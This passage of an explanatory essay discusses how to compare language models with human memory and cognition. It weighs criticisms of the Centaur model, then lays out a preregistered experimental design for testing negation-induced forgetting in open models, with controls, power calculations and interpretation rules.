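*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind because it doesn't propose any mental mechanisms. A good theory also rules out some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember longer lists better than shorter ones, or memories to become easier to retrieve as time passes. Orr and colleagues say that Centaur could reproduce either pattern, and that it would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity well.

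Centaur doesn't predict every kind of behaviour equally well. Binz and colleagues tested it on a study in which people had to predict the choices of either another person or an artificial agent. Centaur predicted the human choices with 64% accuracy and the agent's with only 35%, and the people in the original study had shown the same difference. This doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same training method could fit data from an impossible kind of mind, because the test used Centaur after it had learned from human data.

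Another of their objections seems weaker. They calculate that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data, which suggests it could have memorised the choices. But the additional training changed only the new parameters, about ten per choice, and Centaur also did well with people whose data it had never seen.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that researchers can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't by comparing only outputs. The paper says that Centaur's developers assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not what it is made of. But most functionalists also require the right internal states, connected in the right way, so matching outputs wouldn't be enough for them either.

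The two sides disagree less about the published claims for Centaur than about the original ones. Orr and colleagues say that an early version of the paper presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and that Binz and colleagues toned this down for publication. Binz and colleagues now say that a model that predicts behaviour is a step towards a unified theory and a useful guide for developing one. Binz told Whalen, in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*, that Centaur still "needs to be externally validated by the research community".

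### What makes a comparison fair?

Orr and colleagues also point out that people and Centaur took different tests. In a go/no-go task, for example, people quickly press a key for some stimuli and hold back for others, while Centaur gets a written description of the task. They say that nobody has given people the written version, so there is no direct comparison.

If people were given the same text as the model, a memory test would no longer test their memory. Volunteers with a full n-back transcript in front of them could find the answer by looking back two lines. Taking the text away from the model instead has the same drawbacks as the four-slot store.

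Instructions and practice can be unequal too. Volunteers often get practice trials and can ask questions, while a model may get only one paragraph of instructions. As the n-back results showed, a model may then fail only because it misunderstood the task. A model can also have an unfair advantage, as Centaur did by learning from thousands of other participants' answers, which no volunteer in those experiments could see.

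Which differences between the human and model tests matter depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can remember something at all can reasonably give it the clearest instructions and as much practice as it needs. But to find out whether the same conditions produce the same errors in people and models, the researcher needs to keep the conditions similar or measure the effect of each difference.

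A model that finds a word by searching its context has retrieved it, even if no person could do it that way. The human way of remembering is not the only real one, so a model can remember a word without using a human process.

### What changing the network adds

Anderson thought that behaviour alone couldn't settle whether people store pictures or statements, but that decisive evidence from the brain might. At the time, no neuroscientist had found anything like direct evidence of either. Researchers can read and change every number in an open language model, so the model's side of a comparison with people is now much easier to study.

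A model may contain information that it doesn't use, as Gong found with n-back lures, so examining its internal activity isn't enough by itself. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity became more similar to human brain activity after the extra training. This is another correlation, with the same weakness as a match in behaviour.

If changing one part of a network changes a memory effect, that is evidence that the part helps cause it. Researchers also need to show that changing other parts doesn't do the same, so the studies of induction heads compared removing those heads with removing random ones. Interventions are most informative when they change one effect and leave others intact. For example, disrupting attention sinks removed the primacy effect without harming recall of the last few words, so general damage to the network can't explain the result.

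Such an experiment still identifies a cause only in the model. To claim that people share it, researchers have to describe the process in a way that could apply to both people and the model, and that could turn out to be wrong. Guest and Martin note that brains and neural networks both transform their inputs nonlinearly, but this is true of everything the brain does, so it doesn't explain anything about memory.

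Two clocks with no gears in common can both keep time by counting a regular beat, and slowing the beat would make either one run late. Global matching likewise describes a process that systems with different parts could share, in which familiarity adds up across everything on the list. In a model, researchers could reduce the contribution of the other studied facts and see whether false alarms fall. In people, they can only change the list and see whether the errors change as the theory predicts.

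## What would a well-designed test look like?

Capuano and colleagues found negation-induced forgetting in one of three language models. The other two may have scored too high to show it, and lucky guesses or the wording of the false statements could explain the result in the model that showed forgetting. A researcher who wants to settle the question with newer models can consult several published guides to running psychological tests on models, although the guides sometimes disagree.

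### What the test is for

The researcher first has to choose which claim to test. This test is for the most modest one, that the model's answers show the human pattern. The model should fail more often to report a fact after correctly answering "no" to a false statement about it than after correctly answering "yes" to a true one. The test also covers part of the stronger claim about conditions, because it checks whether the effect depends on the denial or only on the false statement. It can't show that people and models share a process.

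The prediction also needs a number. Suppose the researcher predicts a failure rate of 20% after "yes" and 25% after "no".

### New stories

The researcher writes 40 stories, each about two people and containing 24 pairs of matching facts. In one story, Nora repairs clocks and Ivo repairs bicycles. Renaming Montse and Jordi would not be enough, because models may still recognise a famous test item after a minor change, as Ivanova warns in the guide *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023, revised October 2024). Ivanova also advises caution with model-generated items, since models may do better on text they would be likely to write themselves.

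Even new test items can contain clues to their answers. The Winograd Schema Challenge tested whether models could identify what "it" referred to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small." By 2020, models scored over 90%. But as Ivanova recounts, researchers later deleted the first half of each sentence, or the two objects "it" could refer to, and models still did better than chance because they were partly relying on associations between words.

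The same check works here. The researcher asks "What does Nora repair?" without showing the story, and drops any pair of facts that models can guess. Pairing a nurse with a hospital would probably fail this check.

### A false statement without a denial

After reading a story, the model answers one question about each of 18 pairs. The other six pairs get no question, so each condition covers six pairs.

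| Condition | Question after the story | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Is this true? "Nora repairs clocks." | Yes |
| Denied | Is this true? "Nora repairs bicycles." | No |
| Mentioned | Which language is this sentence in? "Nora repairs bicycles." | English |
| No question | – | – |

Each story has eight versions, so that every pair appears in all four conditions, with questions about either person.

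The "mentioned" condition is the main addition to the original design. In both the denied and mentioned conditions, the model reads a sentence that wrongly connects Nora with bicycles, but it has to reject the connection only in the denied condition. Beltrán considers interference between associations, similar to the fan effect, a plausible explanation of the human result. If the same thing happens in models, they should do equally badly on denied and mentioned facts. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) makes the related criticism that earlier work on models often failed to separate avoiding a repeated word from understanding a negation.

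Research on infants shows how much such a control can matter. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2007 experiment in which infants watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it back down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper. But the climber also bounced at the top of the hill, only in the helper's scene. When other researchers made it bounce in both scenes, infants chose each puppet about equally often.

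The "mentioned" condition also has a weakness. The model has to consult the story to judge whether a sentence is true, but not to name the sentence's language. Mayo and colleagues found that answering a question about an object helps people remember it, even if the answer is "no". A similar benefit in models could hide some of the harm that denial does to memory. If the model remembers denied and mentioned facts equally well, the researcher should add a fifth condition in which the model names the language of a true sentence. Comparing this condition with the confirmed condition would show how much checking the story helps.

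### Questions instead of a retelling

At the end, the researcher asks 24 short questions, such as "What does Nora repair?" The answer "clocks" is correct, "bicycles" is a swap, and any other answer, including "I don't know", is a loss. Swaps and losses both count as failures, but the researcher reports them separately. A model can no longer fail just by leaving something out of a summary.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, give a more general reason for using short questions: a model can have an ability but fail a test because of the other things the test requires, called task demands. Retelling a story, for example, requires a model to decide what is worth including. Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding ways of testing four abilities, including analogical reasoning and word prediction. Models did worse with the more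 demanding methods, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters or less training. Animal researchers have had the same problem. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, describe tests in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward because the container that had carried it was distracting them.

The main measure should be the short open answer, even though Hu and Frank treat choosing from a list as less demanding than producing an answer. A list could hide the effect. A model that couldn't find "clocks" might still rule out "bicycles", having just denied that answer, and would then guess better after a denial than after a confirmation.

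With open models, the researcher can also record probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested models' knowledge of language in two ways. One was to give the model a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The other was to ask it which word is likely to come next. Comparing probabilities generally worked as well or better, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. In this test, the researcher would end the prompt with "In the story, Nora repairs" and compare the probability of "clocks" with that of an object from elsewhere in the story.

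### Does the model understand the task?

None of the statements in this test should contain a negation, because models in the study by Yoon and colleagues often gave the same answer whether or not a question contained "not". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that open models have components that process negation correctly even when the final answer is wrong. Attention in the later layers favours a shortcut, and disabling it greatly improved accuracy. A wrong reply therefore doesn't show that a model can't process negation. But this test still needs correct replies, because a model that says "yes" to a false statement hasn't denied it.

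Models and people first practise on a six-sentence story with feedback. For each type of question, they have ten attempts to get two in a row right, following the procedure that Hu and Lewis used for n-back. In the test itself, the model has to judge at least 95% of the true statements and at least 95% of the false ones correctly, because a single average could hide a tendency to say "no".

The main analysis includes every fact, even those the model misjudged. Dropping the misjudged facts could remove different numbers of difficult facts from the two conditions, as probably happened with ChatGPT-3.5. A second analysis can use only the correctly judged facts.

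### Making the test hard enough

The model now has to judge nearly all the statements correctly but later fail on about 20% of the facts. This is possible if the difficulty comes after the judgements, so once the model has answered the 18 questions, it reads a second story about other people with similar jobs and habits. In a pilot with eight stories that don't appear in the main test, the researcher lengthens this second story until the model fails on 15% to 25% of the facts. Each model gets its own length, which stays the same in all four conditions.

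Some models may answer nearly everything correctly at any practical length. If a model still fails on fewer than 10% of the facts when its context window is half full, the researcher classifies it as at ceiling and doesn't count it as evidence for or against the effect.

Since the first story stays in the context window, "forgetting" in this test means failing to report a fact the model can still read.

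### Prompts, models and people

The researcher writes four wordings of the instructions and spreads them evenly across the story versions. Each version runs once with a blind prompt, which describes a reading exercise, and once with a named prompt, which mentions negation-induced forgetting. That makes 640 runs and 15,360 answers per model, or 1,920 answers per condition under each prompt. Each final question goes to a separate copy of the conversation, so that one wrong answer can't influence the next.

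This more than meets the minimum that Frank (2023) proposed for claims about a model's abilities: dozens of test items and answers, a range of prompts, evidence that the task measures the right thing, and a control condition. But running the test more times doesn't make up for testing too few models. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) compares sampling one model repeatedly to asking one person the same question many times. The researcher therefore tests 12 open models, each from a different developer.

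Ivanova recommends testing people on the same items and wordings, and justifying any differences in procedure. The researcher recruits 320 volunteers, one for each version of each story, which gives 1,920 answers per condition. The volunteers read the first story and answer the same 18 questions. Instead of reading a second story, they do unrelated work for 20 minutes, because the same long text might make the test far too hard for them. They also answer the final questions one after another, because the researcher can't make a separate copy of a person for each question, as is possible with a model's conversation.

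The human data also matter because the effect was found in people using recognition tests and free recall, and it might not appear with questions like "What does Nora repair?" If it doesn't, this test has no human pattern for the models to match.

### How many answers are enough?

A standard formula gives a first estimate of the number of answers needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

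Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For rates of 20% and 25%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

The formula also shows why the pilot work on difficulty matters. If the model failed on only 2% of confirmed facts and denial had the same effect on the odds, the researcher would need about 8,500 answers per condition.

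The estimate of 1,090 assumes that all answers are independent and that denial has the same effect in every story. Suppose instead that the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points would then be roughly:

| Stories | Answers per condition | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,090 | 52% |
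| 12 | 1,920 | 63% |
| 40 | 1,090 | 70% |
| 40 | 1,920 | 86% |

Even these figures are too simple. Answers from the same run may resemble each other, and the effect may depend on the wording, both of which make the result less certain. Testing every fact in every condition makes it more certain. No simple formula handles all of this, so the researcher should use simulation:

1. Estimate from the pilot how much failure rates vary between stories, facts and wordings.
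2. Generate 1,000 artificial data sets with the structure of the planned experiment and a true effect of 5 points.
3. Run the planned analysis on each one and count how often it finds the effect.
4. Repeat this with no true effect. The analysis should then give a significant result in only about 5% of the data sets.

The pilot should not determine the size of the effect to look for, because effects that reach significance in small samples tend to be overestimates. Capuano and colleagues based their minimum of 80 runs on the effect in their pilot, so if that effect was an overestimate, 80 runs were too few.

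### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the main test, the researcher publicly registers the materials, the exact model versions and the analysis. For each model, the analysis is a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log-odds of failure = baseline + condition + prompt + (condition × prompt) + deviations for story and fact

"Prompt" covers both the wording and whether the prompt is named or blind. The effect of condition can vary between stories.

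The two most important comparisons, both with blind prompts, are between denied and confirmed facts and between denied and mentioned facts. The researcher concludes that denial itself has an effect only if both differences are significant. The plan also has to correct for the number of models tested. If none of the 12 models had the effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of finding a significant difference between denied and confirmed facts in at least one of them.

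The smallest effect of interest is 0.29 in log-odds, the difference between failure rates of 20% and 25%. The researcher treats an effect as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.29 and 0.29. Someone who uses models to search medical records might well choose a smaller limit.

The plan also needs rules for answers that are hard to score. A program compares each answer with a list of accepted words, and two people who don't know which condition an answer came from score those the program can't match. Ivanova advises against relying on another language model for this, since it may have trouble with the same items as the model it is scoring. If an answer is unreadable or cut off, the researcher repeats the question once. Refusals and answers that are still unreadable count as missing.

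Abdurahman and colleagues compare such rules to the criteria for excluding volunteers, and recommend checking whether exclusions are related to the conditions. If 3% of the answers were missing for denied facts and none for confirmed ones, the difference in failure rates could be off by more than 2 points, almost half the predicted effect. The researcher therefore repeats the analysis, counting the missing answers in each condition as either all correct or all failures, in every combination. If the conclusion changes, the result is inconclusive.

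### Where the advice conflicts

Ivanova's default is to test people and models under the same conditions, whereas Hu and Levy recommend measuring probabilities, which people can't provide. This design uses short answers to compare models with people, and probabilities only to compare conditions within a model.

Registering a plan can also conflict with improving the prompts. Abdurahman and colleagues recommend registration but say that researchers need some freedom to revise their prompts as they go. Researchers can do both if they revise the prompts on separate pilot stories and stop making changes before the main test.

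The hardest choice concerns closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing some of one model's probabilities, which such studies need. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues note in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that some newer models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set the temperature. Updates are also a risk. Abdurahman and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51.1% in three months.

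Ivanova sees an argument for excluding closed models from basic research, but accepts that people need to know how the products they use behave. The researcher could give closed models the same test with short answers only, record the test dates, and report the results separately from those of the 12 open models.

The checklist by Feuerriegel and colleagues has 14 items, each approved by more than two-thirds of a panel of 80 experts. A memory test also needs to compare several models and consider whether the test materials were in the training data, two steps that are only optional in the checklist because they did not get enough votes.

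### What each result would mean

The researcher should also write down in advance what each result would mean, assuming that the volunteers show the effect and the models pass the comprehension checks.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Models do worse on denied facts than on confirmed and mentioned ones, with both kinds of prompt, all wordings and nearly all models | Open models of this period tend to show the human pattern in this kind of task, and denial adds to the effect of the false statement. The cause may still differ from the one in people. |
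| Models do worse on denied facts than on confirmed ones, but equally badly on mentioned ones | The false statement may be enough to cause the failures. The fifth condition is needed to rule out a hidden effect of denial. |
| The effect appears only with named prompts | The models are responding to the name of the experiment. This is not evidence of a memory bias. |
| The effect appears only in some models, and differs significantly between models | Those model versions show the effect. The result doesn't support a claim about language models in general. |
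| There is no significant effect, and the equivalence test is passed | Any effect in this model is smaller than the chosen limit in this kind of task. |
| There is no significant effect, and the equivalence test is not passed | The result is inconclusive, and the researcher needs more stories. |
| There is no significant effect, and the model is at ceiling | The test was too easy to show whether this model has the bias. |
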